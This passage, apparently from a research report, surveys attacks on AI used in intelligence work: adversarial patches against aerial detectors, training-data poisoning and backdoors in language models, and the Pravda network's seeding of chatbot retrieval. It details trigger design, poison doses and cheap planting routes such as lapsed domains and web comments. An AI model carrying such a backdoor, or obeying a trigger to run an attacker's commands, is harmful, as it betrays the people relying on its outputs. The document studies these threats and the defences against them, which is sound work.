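The owner of a truck can usually alter the scene but not the image itself, so any change has to still work when photographed from far away. Researchers have therefore concentrated on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that change a small area a great deal. A person still sees a truck with a garish poster on it, but the detector's score for the truck may fall below the level at which it draws a box.

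### Posters on car roofs

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first outdoor tests of deceptive patterns seen from above. The researchers adapted YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find cars in overhead pictures. A computer designed patterns to lower the detector's "objectness" score, its estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. The researchers printed the patterns on coated paper and placed them on car roofs or on the ground around the cars. They filmed three cars of their own from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres above a street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

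Their main measure was the car's average score with the pattern divided by its average score without it, so a lower number means a more successful deception.

| Scene | Position of pattern | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, parked in sun | Roof | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, parked in shade | Roof | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, moving | Roof | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
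| Street, parked in sun | Ground | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, sun | Roof | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, shade | Roof | – | – | 0.208 |

The paper reports a reduction of 25 to 85 percent, but these averages support a range of 25 to 80 percent. A car with a reduced score can still be detected. Cars without patterns often scored above 0.9, and a common threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. The white car in the car park kept 0.746 of its score on average. If it started at 0.9, it would have ended at 0.67 and the detector would still have found it, but at a ratio of 0.25 the detector would have missed it.

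The outdoor trial also compared cars with designed patterns only with bare cars, not with cars carrying random patterns. The researchers had tested random patterns on a computer, by pasting them into existing pictures. In pictures of the street, the designed roof pattern cut the score by 71 percent, and a random pattern of the same size cut it by 29 percent. In the car park the figures were 88 and 51 percent. Covering part of a car with almost anything makes it look less like the cars in the archive, so some of the reduction in the table may be due to the covering rather than the design.

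Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the computer tests but used Du and colleagues' figures for outdoor results. They also measured average precision, which accounts for whether the detector still finds the cars. It was 56 for untouched pictures, 20 with a random pattern on the roof and 6 with a designed one. The design made a difference, but an amateur with a random pattern would have achieved most of the reduction.

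### Tyres and painted bombers

Russia has used much cheaper methods in its war against Ukraine. In 2023, satellite pictures showed bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, thought the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that identify targets by comparing them with stored images. According to The Defense Post, Moore said many computer vision models would have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Other observers suggested the tyres masked the aircraft's heat or gave some protection against drones.

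If Moore was right, the tyres are a deliberate distribution shift. An archive of bomber pictures probably includes few bombers covered with tyres, and the ground crew can exploit that gap without knowing anything about the model. Moore's answer was to let military users label new pictures and retrain the model themselves. That should work for tyres, but the model may need retraining again if the ground crew switches to another covering.

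Russia also painted the outlines of aircraft on the tarmac of its airfields, at least 12 of them according to a British intelligence report that The Defense Post cites. The outlines are meant to cause a false alarm, unlike a pattern on a roof, which is meant to cause a miss. They didn't fool people for long. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said satellites had captured the painting in progress, Kyiv Post reported. Russian helicopters later parked on top of some of the painted jets, according to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024).

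The painted aircraft may have been meant to fool machines. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), thought the paint was probably there to divert attack drones with simple cameras that recognise aircraft by shape. Africk, in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, similarly noted that the outlines were unconvincing in sharp satellite pictures but might mislead a basic camera. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* called the effect unclear, since a flat outline no longer looks like a bomber when a weapon approaches at a shallow angle. These are opinions about what Russia intended, and they don't establish that a drone ever targeted a painted aircraft instead of a real one.

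Paint and tyres, if they work at all, work in roughly the same way as the canvas trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. A designed pattern instead exploits the calculations of a particular model. That can make it more effective against that model, but the opponent must know far more to design it.

### Whether the patterns survive outside the laboratory

Some researchers doubt that designed patterns are much of a threat, because they tend to weaken when the angle, the light or the camera changes. In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues told makers of driverless cars not to worry about them, after finding that printed examples lost their effect at different distances and angles. In computer tests by Du and colleagues, the pattern on the ground was more effective than the one on the roof, but outdoors the roof pattern was more effective. Woo and Lee suggest that the ground pattern has to line up with the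 car, so a small error in placement spoils it, while a poster on the roof moves with the car.

Distance is a more serious obstacle for satellites. The roof posters, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, would occupy only about four pixels by three in satellite pictures with 30-centimetre pixels, like those that Al-Emadi and colleagues used. That is far too few to reproduce the posters' details. Du and colleagues wrote of a threat to satellite imagery, but they tested from no higher than 60 metres, so their results are better evidence about low-flying drones.

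The tests also favoured the attacker, because the researchers had full knowledge of the detector and designed each pattern using pictures of the street or car park where they would use it. They report that patterns made for one detector often work poorly against another. A military system with a secret design would be harder to fool, unless its developers built it on a public model that an opponent could study.

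The effects of weather give the sceptics weaker support. When Du and colleagues added simulated rain, snow and fog to the street pictures, the reduction caused by the roof pattern fell only from 71 to 62 percent. Bad weather also helps hide cars without a pattern. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather lowered the detector's average precision on untouched cars from 56 to 34.

### What defences have achieved

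*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attack methods. Most of the defences look for a suspicious area in the picture and remove it before the detector runs. Without a defence, average precision for finding people in pictures with patches was 31. The three best defences raised it to about 76. The pictures showed pedestrians, and the outdoor trials were held at distances of up to nine metres, so the results may not apply to vehicles seen from the air.

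Each of the leading defences has drawbacks. PAD worked well even against attackers who knew how it worked, but it took about 30 seconds per picture, and outdoors it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. A version for tanks with the same fault could erase the tank. NutNet had the highest average and was much faster, but attackers who designed their patterns around it could defeat it more easily. Patches that resemble natural images, such as a picture of a dog, were the hardest to remove, but they were also much weaker attacks. The detectors still scored above 70 against them with no defence.

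Removing patches doesn't help with snow or an unfamiliar angle, but engineers have built tools that warn when a picture is unlike the training data. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) describes one called TARDIS, which examines the activity inside a model instead of its confidence score. It sorts new pictures into familiar and unfamiliar ones, then trains a second, simpler program to tell them apart. In 13 of 17 test setups, the sorting came close to the best possible result. Such a tool might have alerted the Air Force to the change of angle in Simpson's test, though it could not have located the missiles.

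Detecting shifts quickly remains difficult. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), tools that examined a window of data at a time generally detected shifts better than tools that judged each sample separately, which were faster but only modestly effective. A commander who wants targets within minutes may have to rely on the faster, less effective tools.

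## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Data poisoning corrupts a system while it is learning, unlike tyres on a bomber's wings, which change how the aircraft looks on the day it is photographed. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a fault in a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer questions. In earlier estimates, an attacker was assumed to need control of a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means a huge amount of text.

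### Wrong labels, chosen examples and planted documents

The crudest form of poisoning is a wrong label. An annotator paid by an opponent might mark military trucks as buses. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstration on a deep neural network to 2017, when researchers added stickers to pictures of stop signs so that a model would misread signs with stickers. Anyone can find such examples by comparing the labels with the pictures, but in an archive of millions they would have to check the right pictures.

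The comparison doesn't help if every label is correct. Suppose an opponent supplies pictures in which every bus has a white stripe on its roof and no truck has one. A model might learn that a stripe means a bus, and the opponent could then paint stripes on its trucks. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. It is harder to carry out, because the model can also recognise a bus by its shape and ignore the stripe. An opponent could do similar damage by removing examples. Deleting the snowy pictures from an archive, for instance, would create selection bias on purpose. According to Fendley and colleagues, almost all the research concerns added or altered data rather than deletion.

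Language models can learn from unlabeled documents. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The next token serves as the label in the loss function described earlier. Someone who publishes a web page therefore writes both the example and its label, and no annotator reviews either.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

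The backdoor described earlier made a vehicle counter ignore trucks with a white stripe on the roof. If an engineer tests that model on 10,000 pictures and only two contain striped trucks, the backdoor can change its accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to investigate.

Researchers who study backdoors use what Fendley and colleagues call "clean performance" as one measure of an attack's success. An attack scores well if the poisoned model does as well as an untouched one on ordinary inputs. The trigger can be a visible mark or an odd word, but it can also be a topic or a style of writing, which is harder to find by searching for strange strings. Hershkovitz warns of dormant poisoning, which has no effect until a crisis or a particular operation supplies the trigger. A service that tests its models only on peacetime data would probably never come across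 such a trigger.

### Seventy-two models and a trigger for gibberish

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

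The researchers wanted a model that would write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after developers have trained the model to refuse them.

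The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives n successive tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If every token in a text has a probability of one in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. The researchers gave each model 300 openings from texts outside its training set, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

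With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers tested no numbers in between, so fewer than 250 may be enough.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest training set, which had 260 billion. The table gives this percentage for each model size at 20 training tokens per parameter. Its last column shows how many such documents would make up 0.1 percent of the training set, the share Yiming Zhang and colleagues used in an influential 2024 experiment.

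| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Because an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training set, the work doesn't grow with the set, and volume doesn't protect the largest models. A larger set also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. The table doesn't measure how much easier poisoning is than people had thought, because 0.1 percent was a level researchers had chosen to test, not the minimum that would work.

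Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models compensate for the extra clean text because they can learn from fewer examples. The clean text also probably does little to make the model unlearn the response, because it doesn't contain the trigger.

The pattern held for other behaviours. The researchers further trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

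### Simple behaviour and later training

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and an analyst would notice it at once. It could still stop an intelligence service from using a tool, for instance by making the model fail whenever someone asks about a certain weapon. An opponent would usually gain more from a false but well-written assessment, and Souly and colleagues did not try to plant one. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

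Commercial developers train a model in several more stages before anyone uses it. When Souly and colleagues tested the effect of such training, their pretraining backdoors did not survive. Further pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the switch to German. Other researchers had found backdoors that lasted through safety training, especially in large models, but they had inserted theirs after pretraining.

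Two studies from 2026 followed the effects of poisoned pretraining data into later stages of training, with different results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived this clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

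The researchers got that result by poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens, which took about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. With a rarer trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 percent even at that dose. When they cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the rate fell to 1.4 percent, in a single run. The study removes much of the doubt about whether poison can survive later training, but it doesn't establish that a few hundred documents can be enough.

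Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested something closer to a political slant in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Their poisoned texts favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens made a model with 1.3 billion parameters prefer the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time, up from 52.5 percent. After training on clean data to follow instructions, the difference from an unpoisoned model shrank from 19 points to less than three. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it shrank from 19 points to about seven.

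Larger models therefore retained less of the poison in this study but more in the study by Hu and colleagues. The planted behaviours, the poisoned texts and the later training all differed, so the two results don't establish how model size affects retention. A hidden slant is a greater threat to an intelligence service than gibberish, but so far there is only weak evidence that a slant survives later training.

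### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that diluting poisoned data with clean data made little difference to the poison's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

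Their explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together. Training could attribute the German to either, and it tends to choose the task, which is the larger feature. That has no visible effect later, because ordinary conversations don't involve continuing lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this in a simplified model:

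L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0 for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for examples of the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at 0.03.

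The effect also appeared in a small program that reads handwritten digits. The researchers trained it on 500 digits between 0 and 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The program then misread 9.8 percent of other digits with the patch as sevens. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

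A service that buys pictures from two suppliers might therefore test each batch separately, find both harmless, and then create a backdoor by combining them. No such case has been observed. Clarke and colleagues built their own poisoned data, worked mainly on fine-tuning small models, and did not test pretraining. A large enough dose of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data.

### Getting documents into the collection

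None of these experiments required the researchers to plant poisoned data in a real training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had examined that step two years before the 250-document study, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They looked at ten large image collections distributed as lists of web addresses with captions or names, so users had to download the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names had since lapsed, and a stranger could buy them and put up different pictures.

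The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. They bought a few domains to count visits and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own copy, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 percent of cases. They found a different weakness in datasets based on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if the site is copied before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy for everyone who later trains on it.

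Carlini and colleagues did not poison any public collection. They searched two of the collections for signs that someone else had exploited lapsed domains, and found none. Six of the ten collections adopted the protection they recommended.

Graf and colleagues later asked how much planted text would survive the collection and cleaning of web pages. They considered public comments, which let strangers add text to websites they don't own. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. When the researchers simulated planted comments, 71.9 percent survived the conversion of pages into plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed:

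0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages would not accept comments, so far fewer comments would be posted. But they tested nothing on live websites, where protection against automated posting might stop many attempts, and they studied only one openly published set of filters. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed in their analysis because the text collectors did not pick up the ads' content.

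The calculation also combines two kinds of poisoned text that differ greatly in length. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments would total about 9,400 words, a small fraction of the documents' 420,000 tokens. It is unknown whether so little text could plant a backdoor.

### What checks can find

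A provenance check can reveal that a file has changed since someone catalogued it. The maintainer of a collection publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and users reject any download whose hash doesn't match. Most of the collections that Carlini and colleagues studied had no hashes. A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was trustworthy, and the check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. Hashes protect only people who check them, and nearly all the programs for downloading two older collections of face pictures ignored the hashes provided.

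Good records are perhaps most useful after poisoned data is discovered. If investigators trace one poisoned document to a supplier, they can use the records to find everything else from that supplier and every model trained on any of it.

Filters find gibberish and repeated phrases more easily than false claims in ordinary prose. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the slanted claims. The number lists in the German experiment contained nothing suspicious. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, filters would also have to be extremely thorough. If an opponent plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90 percent of them, 250 remain.

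In a model audit, auditors can search the finished system's inputs for unusual strings, try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's internal activity, or compare it with models known to be clean or poisoned. Souly and colleagues point out that searching for unusual strings raises false alarms because ordinary data contain many of them. Auditors may find a backdoor of a familiar type, but they can't try every phrase, so failing to find a trigger doesn't prove there is none. Standard tests of ability don't help detect backdoors either. The largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 percent on such tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned model.

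Because no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and to rehearse how analysts behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. For a system that informs judgments instead of issuing commands, comparing its output with independent sources is the nearest equivalent to an approval step.

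### Poisoning as a weapon of state

If poisoning is easy and hard to detect, a government may want to use it. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in his article for the Lieber Institute that the United States should covertly poison the military AI of opponents such as China and Russia. A poisoned drone might fail to recognise American vehicles, for example. The attack would take little effort compared with finding it, and it could begin before a war. Conti thinks even a suspicion of poisoning could be useful, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may hesitate or return to slower human methods.

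He would treat such operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president's formal approval and notice to Congress. To protect civilians, he would target only military systems and design triggers that work only in defined military situations.

Conti acknowledges that opponents can do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that an opponent might go on using a damaged system and blame Washington for the civilians it kills, and that public trust in AI could suffer. He still believes national security justifies the risk if lawyers and commanders supervise the operations closely.

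Bresnick and Probasco worry more about civilians who use the data. They warn that data corruption as a military strategy has "potentially profound implications for civilian usage of data".

An attacker who alters a private archive inside a military laboratory may confine the damage to models trained there. But if the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same regardless of model size, a few hundred pages on the public web could affect small and large models alike, including models that hospitals use or that the attacker's own government has bought. The attacker also could not recall the documents once other people had copied them.

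Conti's narrow triggers would reduce this danger only if they worked as narrowly as intended. Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor with versions of the trigger absent from the poisoned documents, and these activated it almost exactly as often as the familiar ones. They wanted a trigger that generalised, and other triggers may not, but an attacker can't assume that a model will respond only to the versions in the poisoned documents. A drone that fails to recognise American trucks might also mistake something else for a target.

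Secrecy protects a backdoor but also makes it unreliable as a weapon. An attacker usually can't test the opponent's model to learn whether the poisoned data got through the filters and whether its effects survived later training or the model's replacement. Conti acknowledges that corrupted data would make errors more likely without guaranteeing them, which is too uncertain for a commander deciding whether to send a convoy past enemy drones.

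There is little public evidence that states have tried data poisoning. Conti gives no example of a government poisoning an opponent's military AI. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and cites four cases, but they support a narrower claim. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in 2016, and another is a study of corrupted medical data. The third is the work on LAION and Wikipedia, in which Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the weakness without exploiting it. Only the fourth case involves a state. It is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites whose pages may reach a language model through retrieval as well as training.

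## The Pravda network: web pages written for machines to read

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign manipulation online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network had more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is almost 10,000 articles a day, or about 50 per site. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's pages from the model's training data.

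The network copies these articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives NewsGuard's lower count of 150 sites. About 40 are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites traffic data showing that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than to reach people. The practice became known as "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

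This conclusion is an inference from heavy output and a small audience, which other motives would also explain. Copying articles automatically costs little. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Operators who need to justify a budget have a reason to publish in bulk even if nothing reads the pages. But the pages can reach a language model whatever the operators intended.

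### Training and retrieval

Suppose an analyst asks a language model who shelled a certain village, and the network has published a false account. That account may have been in the model's training data, collected by a web crawler months or years earlier. If so, the model could repeat the claim without linking to a source, and the effect would last until developers retrained or replaced the model. The 250-document experiment suggests that this might not take many pages, though it trained models to produce gibberish rather than to repeat a false claim.

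The account can also reach the model through retrieval, which fetches documents when the model answers a question. The system turns the analyst's question into a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software copies passages from the top few into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links. A page published in the morning can influence an answer that afternoon. Because retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, the influence ends when the search engine drops the page.

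Propaganda certainly gets into training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the late rise occurred because independent publishers began to block crawlers in 2024. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages, so the government-controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14 to about 0.18 percent.

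The share is much larger in some smaller languages. State media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets. An analyst who relies on a model to read Uyghur therefore has more reason to worry about the model's training than one who works in English.

Such material can change a model. In an experiment by Waight and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. This doesn't show that the Pravda network has had a similar effect, and most of the evidence about the network concerns retrieval. NewsGuard accused it of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, and the clearest traces are links to its pages in chatbots' answers. A link is good evidence that software fetched the page. A false claim without a link could come from training, an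 uncited page or a bad guess. Asking the same question with web search switched off would help to distinguish these.

Retrieved pages can also sway a model's answer. When Li and colleagues gave models state media articles about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards the claims of the country the articles came from. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect.

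### One answer in three, or one in twenty

NewsGuard published its audit in March 2025. It chose 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022 and asked ten chatbots about them, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude. It reported that 33 percent of the answers repeated the false claims.

Alyukov and colleagues reported a far lower figure a month later in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, giving each one 13 prompts four times in each city because chatbots' answers vary. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited the network.

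| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | About 15 false stories from the network | 5 prompts from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from the network's pages |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the network | – | 8% |

The choice of questions strongly affects such figures. All 34 citations came in response to the NewsGuard prompts and the obscure claims, which together produced 320 answers, so the rate for those ten prompts was 10.6 percent. The three prompts on widely debunked claims produced 96 answers and no citations. If s is the share of narrow prompts in the test, the expected citation rate is:

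s × 10.6% + (1 − s) × 0%

Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, and this gives the published 8 percent. The same chatbots would have produced a figure of almost 11 percent on a test with only narrow prompts and zero on one with only famous falsehoods.

The average also combines products that behaved differently. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, which gave 80 answers to the ten narrow prompts, so it must have cited the network in roughly 40 percent of them. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers in the study used a link to the network to support a false claim, so most of the false answers did not visibly depend on it.

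The mix of narrow and broad prompts explains at most part of the gap between 5 and 33 percent. The five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, the rate would have been 13 percent. NewsGuard's other stories may have been harder to check, and its other six chatbots may have done worse. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation, and did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules. Without the full prompts and rules, outsiders can't work out how much each of these choices contributed.

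Both studies started from claims the network was known to spread, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter those claims. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users are unlikely to see them, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. This is less reassuring for an intelligence service than for the public, because analysts ask such questions every day.

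### Questions with few reliable sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. If a search system passes ten pages to a model and hundreds of good articles exist on the subject, a planted page has to outrank nearly all of them. If only two good articles exist, the other eight places are open to whatever else matches the query. The prompts that most often led to the network were about details that appeared only on its pages, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

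They present this as an alternative to grooming, but the two explanations are compatible. They define grooming as an attack on training data and reason that, if it had worked, citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, uses the word more broadly, to mean publishing low-quality material in bulk so that AI systems retrieve it. An operator with that aim would do best on subjects nobody else covers, which would produce the same concentration of citations. The study is therefore evidence against widespread corruption of the models' training, but much weaker evidence on whether retrieval is being manipulated.

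Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create data voids on purpose, and The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* also stresses this concession. *Talking points*, an investigation by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target data voids. A simple way to create a void is to invent an event. No honest reporter has written about a battle that didn't happen, so at first every page about it comes from the people who made it up.

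Of the 30 answers that cited the Pravda network without supporting a false claim, about two-thirds called the claim unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest treated the network's pages as one side of "conflicting reports". An analyst could conclude from these answers that the facts were in dispute, when one side had invented its claims. Only one of the 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

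A void can close once a false story becomes well known. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried some of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. One was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The writer called the test anecdotal, and the results may also reflect NewsGuard's own publicity, which gave fact-checkers and search engines time to catch up. Tests that reuse old falsehoods may show chatbots improving even if the chatbots remain just as vulnerable to new ones.

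On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the U.S. Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

### Newer models and local American races

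No one appears to have published a repeat of either 2025 audit on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos. *GEO for Geopolitics* tested five leading models on material from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under sanctions and has links to the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin.

According to the summary in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), 16.6 percent of 3,000 answers, or about 500, served the operation's purpose. Another 30.9 percent discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. These figures don't establish that chatbots have become worse since the Harvard study or better since NewsGuard's, because the researchers studied a different operation and "served its purpose" is a looser test than repeating a particular falsehood. But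 the figures make it hard to argue that newer models no longer have the problem.

The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links. The researchers found that 98 percent of the web pages they audited gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to copy text. The pages also contained many statistics and few hedges, and their claims were attributed to invented sources. Miller says models wrongly treat these features as signs of authority. More than 50 companies legally sell services that make a client's pages more likely to appear in AI answers, so an operation can learn the techniques from ordinary marketing.

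Fake local news sites have applied similar techniques to American elections. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026), published by CyberScoop, describes sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". VisionHeight, an Israeli security firm, first described 37 sites in six states. By 15 October it had traced the operation to at least 14 states and 460 pages.

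Each state usually had five or six sites, some posing as news outlets and others as opinion pages, and they cited one another. The text would bore a human reader because it stated hundreds of times, with small changes, that a named candidate was the stronger choice for voters who cared about housing, taxes or some other issue. Each of these sentences closely matches a question that a voter might ask a chatbot. The sites' settings explicitly allowed the crawlers of major American AI companies, which many real news sites block. Local races tend to attract little reporting, so a few dozen pages may be enough to fill the gap.

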